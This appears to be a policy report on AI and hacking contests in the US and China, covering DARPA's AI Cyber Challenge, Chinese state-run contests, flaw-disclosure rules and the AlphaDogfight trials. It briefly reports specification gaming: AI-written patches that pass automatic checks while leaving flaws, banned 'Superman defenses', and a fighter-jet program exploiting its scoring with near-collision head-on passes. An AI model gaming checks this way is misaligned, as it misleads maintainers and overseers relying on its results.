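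DARPA held back only the technical papers in which teams described their systems. It did not intend to show these to anyone outside the government except support contractors under nondisclosure agreements, although in 2004 it had published the equivalent papers from the desert race. The wording suggests a commercial motive rather than concern about misuse, since DARPA assured teams that it would not pass on the papers to let contractors copy or commercialise their work. The rules did not prevent teams from publishing the same details themselves, and at least one published its code.

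### China's Robot Hacking Games

In September 2017, 22 teams brought server racks to a conference room in Wuhan for China's first International Robot Hacking Game. They had decorated the racks with the same lights, coloured trim and logos as those at the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Cary found differences in scoring and structure, but both contests tested the ability to find, exploit and patch flaws automatically.

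Three government bodies supervised the event: the Ministry of Education, the Central Cyberspace Administration and the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Cary says the bureau's motive for joining is unclear, because some of its regional offices take part in hacking operations but it also handles the security of government computers.

Only three foreign teams competed, from the United States, Ukraine and Russia. A researcher from the University of California, Riverside, who had taken part in DARPA's contest probably led the American team, though Cary could not confirm this. A source familiar with the event told Cary that one of the losing Chinese teams had simply copied open-source code from a participant in the American contest. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, beat every other team, including the one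 that Cary counts as a finalist in DARPA's Las Vegas contest.

China then held the games regularly, with at least seven finals by 2021. IntegrityTech, a Chinese security company, hosted all of them and owns the format. Prizes were about $50,000, compared with $250,000 in private contests, because the government had ordered lower payouts for contests with official involvement. Cary argues that money mattered less than politics, because party committees in universities and companies could push their organisations to take part, and a capable laboratory that stayed away would look out of step. If so, an American-style condition attached to the prize money would have had little force there, since the party's backing drew entrants as cash does in a US contest.

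Military bodies went from competing in the contests to organising them. In 2019 the Information Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) helped oversee the third Qiangwang Cup, whose organisers described it as having a natural tendency towards "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. At the time, the university belonged to the department responsible for military hacking. In 2021 a state laboratory ran the Zongheng Cup, in which an automated system supported two human players on each team. Cary infers from researchers' job affiliations and an earlier military reorganisation that the laboratory is under the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development.

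Hosting a contest gives an army a close look at the best tools and the people who build them, but it does not show that the army used either. Cary expected military and intelligence hackers to adopt the technology in parts, and knew of no complete system that could find, exploit and patch flaws on its own in real use.

### How far the American contest caused the Chinese ones

The resemblance in Wuhan was deliberate. Chinese policy journals had followed DARPA's contest since 2014. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank who had helped write China's plans for AI, called Mayhem's brief lead over human teams the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol earlier in 2016. In a 2017 article on the lessons of American automated cyber defence, Xu urged China to speed up work on robots that could repair, attack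 and defend networks. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, reportedly tried to acquire technology from the winners of the American contest.

But Xu was reacting to more than one event. AlphaGo's victory had already persuaded many people that machines could beat experts at hard intellectual tasks. In spring 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected computers around the world, including in China. President Xi Jinping had set the goal of making China a "cyber powerhouse" in 2014, two years before the Las Vegas final. Any of these could have led China to invest in automated hacking without an American prize.

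China also had what it needed to hold its own contest. Cary and Benincasa studied more than 120 hacking contests held in China since 2004. The Qiangwang Cup began in 2015, before the Las Vegas final. Capture the flag was a public format that DARPA itself had borrowed, and much of the relevant research was in open academic papers. The military academy won only 13 months after the American final, which suggests that its researchers had earlier work to build on.

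DARPA's contest probably supplied the format of the Chinese contests and much of their timing. Without it, a series devoted to fully automated hacking would probably have come to China later, and perhaps in a different form. The evidence for a transfer of capability is much weaker, consisting mainly of one anonymous account of a team that copied code and lost, and a report that Huawei approached the winners.

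Stricter release terms would therefore have changed little. DARPA could have forbidden finalists to publish their code, but that would have inconvenienced defenders who wanted to build on it as well as the copying team. It could have withheld the logs and test programs, but Chinese organisers were able to write their own. They mainly took the idea of the event, which DARPA had deliberately promoted. It invited an audience, streamed the final and stated in its rules that the programme would "draw widespread attention" to the technology.

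DARPA held no second contest of the kind and instead moved automated patching and exploitation into separate research programmes. Schneier, in *Robot Hacking Games*, called this inexplicable, because a contest that tests all the parts together has a power that separate projects lack. Cary advised Washington to consider spending more, starting with public competitions with prizes large enough to turn winners into businesses. A prize can thus feed a race, since an American contest encouraged a Chinese series, which an American analyst then cited as a reason for more American contests. DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge two years later, though nothing shows that Cary's advice prompted it.

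### From robot hackers to AI agents

Public information about Chinese contests became scarcer after 2021. The later events that got coverage look different from the one in Wuhan. Language models have replaced hand-written reasoning systems, and organisers often let people and machines play together.

| Date | Contest | Bodies in charge | What competed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | International Robot Hacking Game | Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Education | Automated systems |
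| 2019 | Third Qiangwang Cup | Cyberspace Administration, PLA Information Engineering University | Automated systems |
| 2021 | Zongheng Cup | Laboratory linked to the PLA's Equipment Development Department | Two people and an automated system per team |
| January 2026 | Tianfu Cup | Ministry of Public Security | Teams attacking commercial products, at least one using AI |
| August 2026 | AI Cybersecurity Challenge, Hong Kong | Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and others | AI agents |
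| November 2026 | Tenth Qiangwang Cup | Hosts include the Information Engineering University, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance | People and AI agents |

The Hong Kong contest is the closest successor to the robot games. It drew 290 teams from inside and outside China, and 40 reached the final, where they deployed AI agents of their own design in a simulated network, according to 中国网信杂志's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026), a report from the magazine of China's internet regulator. A year earlier, a team from Xi'an Jiaotong University came second in an AI security hackathon with an autonomous system for breaking into networks, according to the university's announcement (XJTU, 2025).

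The Qiangwang Cup is much larger. For the tenth edition, 14,196 people registered in 3,206 teams, and 32 teams met in Zhengzhou on November 28 and 29, 2026. A new mixed format included teams' AI agents in attack and defence for the first time. According to a local newspaper report, 郑州晚报's *十载筑强网 AI来参战 第十届“强网杯”32支战队郑州巅峰对决* (2026), the contest now tests whether a team can build an agent that makes its own decisions and stays stable under attack. The PLA's hacking university, which Cary had noticed in 2019, was still among the hosts.

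In August 2026, 457 student teams demonstrated security projects and answered judges' questions at the Great Wall Cup in Harbin, an official contest that did not test automated hacking. One host was the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which researchers cited by Cary identify as the State Security ministry's 13th Bureau. A naval engineering university was among the 60 teams that won first prizes, and the academy that had won in Wuhan took a second prize, according to 崔 (2026), in *第三届“长城杯”网数智安全大赛（作品赛）决赛在哈尔滨圆满举办*. Intelligence and military bodies are routinely involved in Chinese security contests, so their presence at an automated hacking contest is weaker evidence of a special plan for automated hacking than it would be in the United States.

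The scoring idea from 2016 has lasted better than the machines that competed under it. In CyberArena, a research contest from a group that includes UC Berkeley and UC Santa Barbara, two AI agents attack each other's servers for three 20-minute rounds. Successful attacks, holding off the opponent and keeping services working each count for a third of the score. An agent that protects itself by switching off its service loses points, much as it would have under DARPA's rules.

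CyberArena also shows why an active opponent matters. Three leading models could each solve the same 30 problems when nobody was defending. Once an opponent could patch, their success rates on those problems fell to between 35% and 52% by the third round, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The researchers isolated each side's environment and connected only the servers under attack. But 26 of their 40 problems came from publicly known flaws in real open-source software, so an attack that works in this arena may also work on an unpatched computer outside it, a risk that DECREE had ruled out.

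### Who hears about a flaw first

The flaws that machines find in real software are valuable to spies. Until 2017 Chinese teams dominated the Pwn2Own contest, whose organisers pass every winning flaw to the software's maker for repair. That year Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued publicly that flaws Chinese experts discover should stay in China. By 2018 the Chinese teams had left Pwn2Own, China had launched its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, and a new regulation required participants in Chinese contests to report flaws to the government first, according to a 2025 Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal.

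In 2021 China extended the duty beyond contests. According to Insurance Journal, Chinese researchers must report any flaw they find in the course of their work to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours or face stiff penalties. The rules also limit how companies can share the information before the government has had a chance to act. China's foreign ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support telling a product's makers directly, including foreign ones. Both descriptions can be true, since a researcher may be free to warn Microsoft and still have to make sure the industry ministry knows within two days.

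This has the same form as a disclosure term that a careful sponsor might attach to a prize, and a government could defend it in the same words. Its effect depends on what the recipient does with the report. In 2019 Google reported that a flaw from the first Tianfu Cup closely resembled one used in a hacking campaign against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. Leaked chat logs from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, include a discussion of asking the Ministry of Public Security for flaws found at the cup. According to Lawfare, i-Soon's employees believed that provincial security agencies passed such flaws to contractors for use in operations. US prosecutors later charged several of them, and China rejects the allegations. This evidence doesn't prove that officials routinely use contest entries in attacks, but the separate pieces are consistent with one another.

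American agencies also keep flaws secret so they can use them. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that it had allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. But the agency has no general power to make private researchers hand over the flaws they find, so it has to discover flaws itself or buy them.

The reporting rule would have been pointless in Las Vegas, because the test programs existed nowhere else. It matters more as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. The Tianfu Cup returned in January 2026 after a two-year break. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* names the organiser as the Ministry of Public Security, from which i-Soon's employees had discussed getting the cup's flaws. Zhou's company, 360, won. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that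 360 credits a system of cooperating AI agents with about half of the flaws it found at the contest. The company credits the system with nearly 1,000 flaws in all, including more than 50 serious ones in products such as Windows, Office and Android. At least one of these claims is doubtful, since Microsoft credits researchers in Taiwan and South Korea with a Windows flaw that 360 says it discovered.

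Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thinks 360's system probably falls short of the best American models but that the law makes up some of the difference. He argues in Insurance Journal (2026) that closer ties between Chinese companies and the state let improvements in discovery "translate more directly into offensive use". The 48-hour deadline adds to this advantage because a software maker that hears of a flaw at the same time as the ministry can take months to write a patch, test it and get it to every user, while a hacking unit with a working attack can start the same day.

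## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, seven years after the Las Vegas final of its first contest for cyber reasoning systems, DARPA announced a second. By then language models could read and write code well, and DARPA wanted systems that used them to repair the open-source software that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on. It ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, and set aside $29.5 million for prizes. This time the systems worked on real software, and every finalist had to publish its system for anyone to use.

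### Real programs with planted flaws

DARPA accepted 42 teams for the semifinal in August 2024. The top seven each won $2 million and had a year to improve their systems. Before the semifinal, DARPA also offered up to seven small businesses $1 million each, based on a written plan, so they would not have to work unpaid until the results came in.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final. Some of them built the winning system and others work for Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest, so they had data that outsiders lacked. The seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks built from open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and several programs that handle medical data. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code. They wrote most by hand, imitating old flaws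 without copying them, so that a language model could not reproduce a memorised answer.

Some tasks covered a project's entire code. In others, the system received a proposed change and had to work out what it had broken, as a maintainer does before accepting a contribution. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. According to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that DARPA's programme manager showed at the results ceremony, the seven teams spent a total of $359,000, about 38% of the amount available. That came to roughly $152 for each successful submission.

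DARPA could not isolate this contest as fully as the 2016 one because the systems needed language models that run on the model owners' servers. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) allowed each system to reach the contest's servers, approved model providers and the material it needed to build the software, but nothing else on the internet. Teams that tried to bypass these limits faced disqualification.

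The use of real software made a bigger difference. The programs contained flaws that nobody had planted, and an input that triggered one of them could work on any computer running the same version. By contrast, an attack written for DECREE, the special operating system used in 2016, would not run on an ordinary computer. Inputs that triggered the new planted flaws were harmless elsewhere because DARPA kept those flaws out of the public versions.

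DARPA required less attacking in the AI Cyber Challenge than in its 2016 contest, where machines attacked each other's software. A system proved that a flaw existed by supplying data that made the program crash. It earned no points for turning the crash into control of a computer, which is a separate and often difficult step.

### A scoring formula that favoured repair

A proof that a flaw existed earned between 1 and 2 points, and a working patch earned between 3 and 6. DARPA (2025) described this as giving repair three times the weight of discovery. Within each range the score depended on speed. DARPA multiplied the maximum by

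τ = 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time),

which falls steadily from 1 at the start of a task to 0.5 at the deadline.

Suppose a system has 12 hours to examine a whole project. It submits proof of a flaw after three hours, with nine remaining, so τ is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. After six hours it submits a working patch, for which τ is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. It then states that the patch and the proof concern the same flaw. A correct pairing earns half of their combined value, here 3.125 points, while an incorrect one loses points. The total is 9.375 points, compared with 1.75 for a system that submitted only the proof.

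DARPA then adjusted for accuracy by multiplying the score for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. If the system in the example also submitted three useless patches, three of its six submissions would be accurate. The multiplier would be 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, and the score would drop only to about 8.8. The organisers kept the penalty mild so that teams would try new techniques, but a maintainer would be less tolerant of a contributor if three out of every four patches were useless.

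The penalty, though mild, decided second place. Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, had more points than the New York firm Trail of Bits before the penalty, but lost 16.3 points because only 44% of its submissions were accurate. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Team Atlanta, which combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize by a wide margin.

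The extra weight on repair also affected the ranking. A university team called 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws, but it lost most of its repair points because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches, and it came sixth.

DARPA tried to ensure that the patches were real repairs. It tested each one against every proof of the same flaw that any team or organiser had produced, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering the flaw would fail. It also banned what it called "Superman defenses", such as fixing a program that frees the same piece of memory twice by deleting every instruction that frees memory. The program would stop crashing, but it would gradually use up the computer's memory.

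This scoring gave teams a strong reason to build good patchers, but the finished systems still contained the flaw-finder, and anyone who downloads one can run the search and ignore the repairs. The new rules were also more lenient than those of 2016 in one respect: a system that only found flaws could still score points in 2025, while under the 2016 rules a machine that repaired nothing scored zero in the qualifying round.

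### Compulsory publication

DARPA ran the contest under the general prize statute, so it had to write a publication requirement into the terms. The *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required all finalists to release both their semifinal and final systems as open-source software within two weeks of the end of the final. The requirement covered any language models a team had trained for the contest, but not commercial products or anything the team had owned before the contest began.

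If a team missed the deadline, DARPA could publish the system itself. Before competing, finalists had to give DARPA all the code needed to build and run their systems, so it could enforce the requirement to publish even after it had paid the prizes. Four teams published on the day of the results, August 8, 2025, and DARPA later reported that all seven systems were available.

Finalists had to use a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, whose standard definition of open source does not let a licence forbid particular uses. A finalist therefore could not have banned criminal or military use of its system and still met DARPA's terms. The sample licence in the final guide lets anyone use the software "without restriction".

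The closest thing to a limit on misuse is a requirement in the 2024 rules that teams develop their systems to find and fix vulnerabilities in the contest's tasks. A team whose system had "other missions" needed written clearance from the organisers. Breaking this requirement was grounds for disqualification, as were attacking rivals and tampering with the scoring, so it bound teams only while they could still be disqualified. The final guide also bans hacking the contest's infrastructure and using the donated computing for other purposes. Neither document restricts what a team, or anyone who downloads its system, may do after the contest.

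DARPA also required teams to follow the terms of service of the companies that supplied the models. Those terms, which DARPA did not write, may be the most lasting protection, because the published systems rely heavily on commercial models and a provider can cut off a customer who uses one for crime. A determined attacker could still replace the commercial model with one that runs on private hardware.

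### Reporting the real flaws

DARPA expected the competing systems to find flaws that the organizers had not planted, and it awarded points for them. Before the final, it promised to disclose these flaws according to the Linux Foundation's practices, under which maintainers learn of a flaw first and have a chance to fix it. For people outside the contest, this rule matters more than any other because they were already running the flawed software.

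*Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), describes how the reports were handled. The Linux Foundation's security group brought in OSTIF to manage them, and OSTIF hired a specialist firm, Ada Logics, to reproduce every suspected flaw. Maintainers heard about a problem only after Ada Logics had confirmed it, and in several cases they received a machine-written patch with the report. This process was meant to spare maintainers the poor-quality AI reports that already took up much of their time.

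DARPA also kept details of the flaws private. It planned to release the contest's data in October 2025, but only after the maintainers had been told about the flaws. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still listed the contest database as awaiting release, and they left details of the real flaws out of their study.

The weak point was that DARPA published the systems while withholding the list of flaws they had found. In 2026, organisers and maintainers were still working on unpatched flaws from the final, months after the systems had become available for anyone to download and run on the same projects. Woeste gives some evidence that others can find the same flaws again. Several projects fixed problems before anyone had reported them, probably because the teams had shared their test harnesses, small programs that feed data into part of the software, and running these revealed the same flaws. This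 helped the maintainers, but an attacker with the published systems could also have found the flaws. A sponsor could reduce this risk by delaying publication of the tools until the flaws are fixed, though other defenders would also have to wait for them.

### Reconciling the counts

DARPA reported in its official results, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), that the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the ceremony it had announced 70 planted flaws, which gave rates of 77% and 61%, the figures Axios reported. DARPA later corrected the total, but the numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

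The counts of real flaws are harder to reconcile.

| Source | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws patched | Real flaws found | Real flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney, August 2025 | 54 of 70 | 43 | 18 | 11 |
| DARPA, corrected results | 54 of 63 | 43 | 18 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 25 | 12 |
| Woeste, May 2026 | Not given | Not given | 27 | Not given |

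None of these sources explains the differences. Timing probably accounts for some of them, since DARPA announced its count of 18 before Ada Logics had finished checking. The counts probably also differ because there is no single right way to count flaws. One of the contest's programs contained five planted errors of the same kind in a single function. The organisers counted these as five flaws, but some of the finalists' systems treated them as one.

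Ada Logics reproduced all 27 flaws, but Woeste reports that some were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they don't regard such an error as a vulnerability. An existing public testing service had already found another of the 27, though the affected project had not yet fixed it.

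DARPA also compared the final with the semifinal, in which the teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. Several changes besides the teams' own progress could have contributed to the rise in the share of flaws found, from 37% to 86% in a year. The organisers used different programs, gave the teams more freedom over how they ran their systems and no longer required a team to find a flaw itself before it could earn points for patching it. The commercial language models had also improved, and would have done so without the contest.

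Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the final was by running simple tools on the same tasks. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, a general programming assistant running on a model from February 2025, correctly patched 33 when given proof of each flaw. They concluded that a system that only applied such basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from staying in operation, while the systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final.

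The finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed, mainly because their language models could work out from the code what kind of input a program expected. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had a proposed change to examine, which narrowed the search. Maintainers review such changes all the time, so this skill is useful for defence, but attackers can examine public changes in the same way.

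### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The most important technical finding for safety is that patches can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. To repair the planted flaws, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Code, a general-purpose assistant, and a simple research tool built for security patches. Automatic checks tested whether the software still built, the original crash was gone and the project's own tests passed. Two people then reviewed each patch that had passed and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the research tool's 57 (46%).

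Some patches suppressed the crash but left the underlying error. Others closed one route to a flaw and missed another. In an image library, a patch removed the crash but gave pixels along the edge of the picture the wrong colour. One repair introduced a memory leak. Automatic tests caught none of these faults because they cover only what their writers thought of.

These rates do not apply to the finalists, most of which did better. Zhang and colleagues put patch accuracy at 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits. Shellphish, the university group that came third in 2016, reached 100%, partly because it filtered its patches strictly before submitting them. Theori scored 32% and the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain 23%, though both scores reflect bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks.

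A wrong patch can be worse than none, because the maintainer marks the flaw as fixed and stops looking, while the published change shows attackers where it is. DARPA reduced this risk by testing patches against every team's proofs, but a patch can pass all of those tests and still change what the program does. People therefore have to review the patches, which is expensive. The language models in this experiment cost $341 to run, while reviewing their patches took one person two weeks.

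### The adoption fund

A published tool may go unused. When DARPA announced the winners, it and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists that put their systems to work on software important to critical infrastructure. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they dealt with the software's maintainers. This gave DARPA some influence over the finalists after the main prizes.

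By the time the fund closed in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the widely used database SQLite. DARPA had paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. The remaining $570,000 went unclaimed.

The teams had to change their systems to do this work. The contest had supplied the harnesses and a fixed format for the results, but maintainers wanted reports that a person could read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine medical device software, because manufacturers usually ship it as machine code, which language models read much less well than source code. Cybersecurity Dive calls this project, done with the Department of Health and Human Services, the biggest success so far with critical infrastructure.

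Infrastructure operators were otherwise slow to take part. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not see how the technology would work on their equipment, and others thought their own staff were good enough. Interested engineers often could not get permission. Much industrial equipment is also old and customised, so operators may be unable to install an available patch or test it safely beforehand. DARPA hopes the systems' ability to check their own patches will persuade these operators.

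Power station owners who have never heard of the contest may still benefit from it. Equipment makers build open-source components into their products, so a repair to a component can eventually reach a power station, but only if the manufacturer adopts the new version and the operator installs it.

### Whether publication helped defenders more than attackers

DARPA and the finalists argue that the systems fix flaws in software as well as find them. Zhang and colleagues compare them to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for testing open-source projects, which lets defenders find flaws before criminals do. Many maintainers who need such tools are volunteers and could not pay for a commercial product. The systems also work best with a program's source code and a way to build it, which a company has for its own private software but an outsider usually lacks.

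Anyone can read the code of open-source software, but defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't yet patched, and doesn't need an AI tool that can write a good repair. Defenders have to confirm the flaw, fix it correctly and get the fix to every user. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the same tools could give attackers an advantage.

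There is good evidence that the contest helped defenders. The teams have reported many flaws besides the 83 found under the adoption fund, though the lists may overlap. FuzzingBrain, which grew out of the fourth-place entry, lists 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, nine of which now have fixes, according to Woeste, and 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in and around the Linux kernel.

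But the people who built the systems made these discoveries, and they could have done so without publishing anything. The benefit of the open-source requirement is what outsiders have done with the code, and there is much less evidence of that. The Linux Foundation's security group now hosts two of the resulting projects and is developing good practice for using them. Zhang and colleagues could compare all seven designs only because the code was available. Neither Woeste nor Cybersecurity Dive gives a count of flaws that unconnected defenders have found with a published system. One reason may be that many volunteers cannot run the original versions, which the finalists designed for large cloud clusters and ran at hundreds of dollars per task. The same obstacles deter casual criminals but would hardly deter an intelligence service.

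None of these accounts describes an attack that used a finalist's system. This is only weak reassurance, because most of their information comes from people who ran the contest or competed in it, and those people would be unlikely to see such an attack. A flaw that an attacker finds with a published system looks like any other flaw, and the attacker has no reason to reveal how they found it.

The tests with basic tools suggest that publication did not help attackers much. Anyone could already run a fuzzer, which was enough to find more than half of the planted flaws. The finalists' combined advantage over it was 22 of the 63 flaws, about a third, and no single team found all 22. Anyone with a good language model could also have built some of that capability independently. Publication therefore probably did more good than harm, but the good was limited too, since defenders also had fuzzers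 and language models. The judgement would be different for a contest whose winner could do something nobody else could.

### Frontier models and the backlog of unfixed flaws

In 2026 general-purpose models overtook the contest as a source of newly found flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but considered it too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. DARPA's release policy was the opposite. Former contestants were unimpressed by the alarm. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive, "This is the world that we've been living in for a while now."

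They also argued that their own systems were much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company could spend $50,000 or $75,000 searching its code with Claude and get little of value. Theori sells a flaw-finding service based on its contest entry, so its researcher had a commercial reason to play down a rival. The two approaches also overlap, because the finalists' systems direct language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and improve when those models do.

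Frontier models have worked on a much larger scale. The seven finalists found 83 flaws in about seven months under the adoption fund. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. That June, Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, had dozens of engineers working with OpenAI's models, including the security-specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week. Not every bug is a vulnerability, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the company clearly found the newest commercial models worth using.

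The contest therefore probably contributed little to this acceleration. It trained teams to build reliable systems around language models and persuaded some sceptics that automated repair was practical, but it did not produce the models. DARPA did hope to influence them, since the final guide lists adapting "foundational AI models" to security among the contest's aims. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits and provided technical support, so they could follow the teams' work closely. It is unclear whether this changed any later model, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to improve their models' programming skills anyway.

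Restricting the seven published systems would have done little to slow the surge in reported flaws that followed. Spending more on repair might have been more useful, because finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has. In the first week of its project with OpenAI, Trail of Bits sent maintainers 64 proposed code changes and reported 51 other issues across 19 projects, with many more still going through confidential disclosure. The company acknowledged that maintainers were already stretched and now had to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms.

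AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have put $12.5 million into helping open-source projects deal with the flood of AI-generated reports. That is almost nine times DARPA's adoption fund, and most of the donors also sell the models that produce such reports. OSTIF did this kind of work after the final, and confirming 27 issues took repeated rounds of testing and meetings between the seven teams, Kudu Dynamics and the Linux Foundation's security group. Trail of Bits, with its new models, can produce hundreds in a week.

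## Contests in air combat and drone swarms

The two cyber contests produced programs that attack and repair software. The Pentagon has also held contests for AI that would fly armed aircraft, where an error could kill people within seconds. In 2020, DARPA ran a tournament in which AI programs flew simulated fighter jets, and in January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that lets one person command a swarm of drones. The sponsor of a weapons contest is usually also the future customer, so it has leverage over the winners that DARPA never had over the driverless car industry.

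### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials led into Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme meant to get pilots to trust AI with close-range fighting. Eight teams each wrote a program to fly a simulated F-16. *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020) reports that the programs first flew against five opponents written by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They then fought each other, and on August 20, 2020, the best one faced a human pilot.

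The trials were closer to a funded research programme run as a tournament than to a prize challenge in the strict sense. DARPA chose the eight teams in advance, Host calls them contractors, and press accounts of the final mention no prize money. The winner gained publicity and a better position for later military work.

The winner was Heron Systems, a small Maryland company that beat Lockheed Martin in the last match between programs. According to The Next Web (2020), it used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. Heron's program then beat the human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", served in the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human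 Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

In the earlier matches, Heron's aircraft turned straight towards the opponent, fired as the two flew at each other and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally forbid human pilots to face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The scoring made the tactic pay. Lockheed Martin's team later described the simulated gun, which could hit anything within one degree of the aircraft's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Against a target r feet away, it did damage each second of

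d = (3,000 − r) / 2,500.

The rate is 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet, and a maximum of 1 at 500 feet. A program therefore did best by keeping its nose on the opponent until the two were 500 feet apart. A pilot in training must never get closer than that. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover those last 500 feet in less than 0.3 seconds.

A head-on pass exposes both aircraft, so it favours whichever side aims better. Heron's program had exact information about the position and movement of both jets, which Aviation Today (2020) notes "never happens in actual theater". Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE for DARPA, told The Next Web that Heron's program might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation.

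Training rules exist to keep the pilots on both sides alive. AlphaDogfight's scoring did not account for that, and reinforcement learning tends to find whatever the score allows. In DARPA's 2007 contest, by contrast, judges checked whether cars obeyed traffic laws, so teams built cars that did. Leaving the separation rule out of AlphaDogfight made the 5–0 result hard to interpret, because a pilot who had spent his career avoiding head-on gun attacks lost to a program that had practised them without restriction. It also meant that nobody could safely put the winning behaviour into a real aircraft without changing it. Still, the omission was not obviously a mistake, because a simulated collision hurts nobody and a pilot at war might well take the shot.

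### From simulation to the X-62A

DARPA had always planned that move. In its announcement of the result, reposted by DefenceTalk, it said that ACE would go on to test algorithms and measure pilots' trust "on actual aircraft". DARPA ran the full-scale tests on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School had modified so that experimental software could fly it.

AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the AI off. If the experimental software pushed the aircraft towards an unsafe condition, the aircraft's systems also automatically disconnected the software and returned control to the safety pilot. DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights but found differences from the simulator, which is a good reason for having had both protections.

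In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 over California. The testers tried nose-to-nose passes only after the initial defensive manoeuvres had gone well. The two jets closed at about 1,200 miles an hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times the smallest gap in Heron's simulated fights. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. In May 2024, the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while it manoeuvred against another F-16, and the jets came within about 1,000 feet of each other.

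The team worked quickly despite the extra caution. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It went from the first AI flight to a dogfight against a human pilot in under ten months. The first flight itself came 28 months after AlphaDogfight, a longer wait during which developers had to adapt their programs to a real aircraft as well as make them safe.

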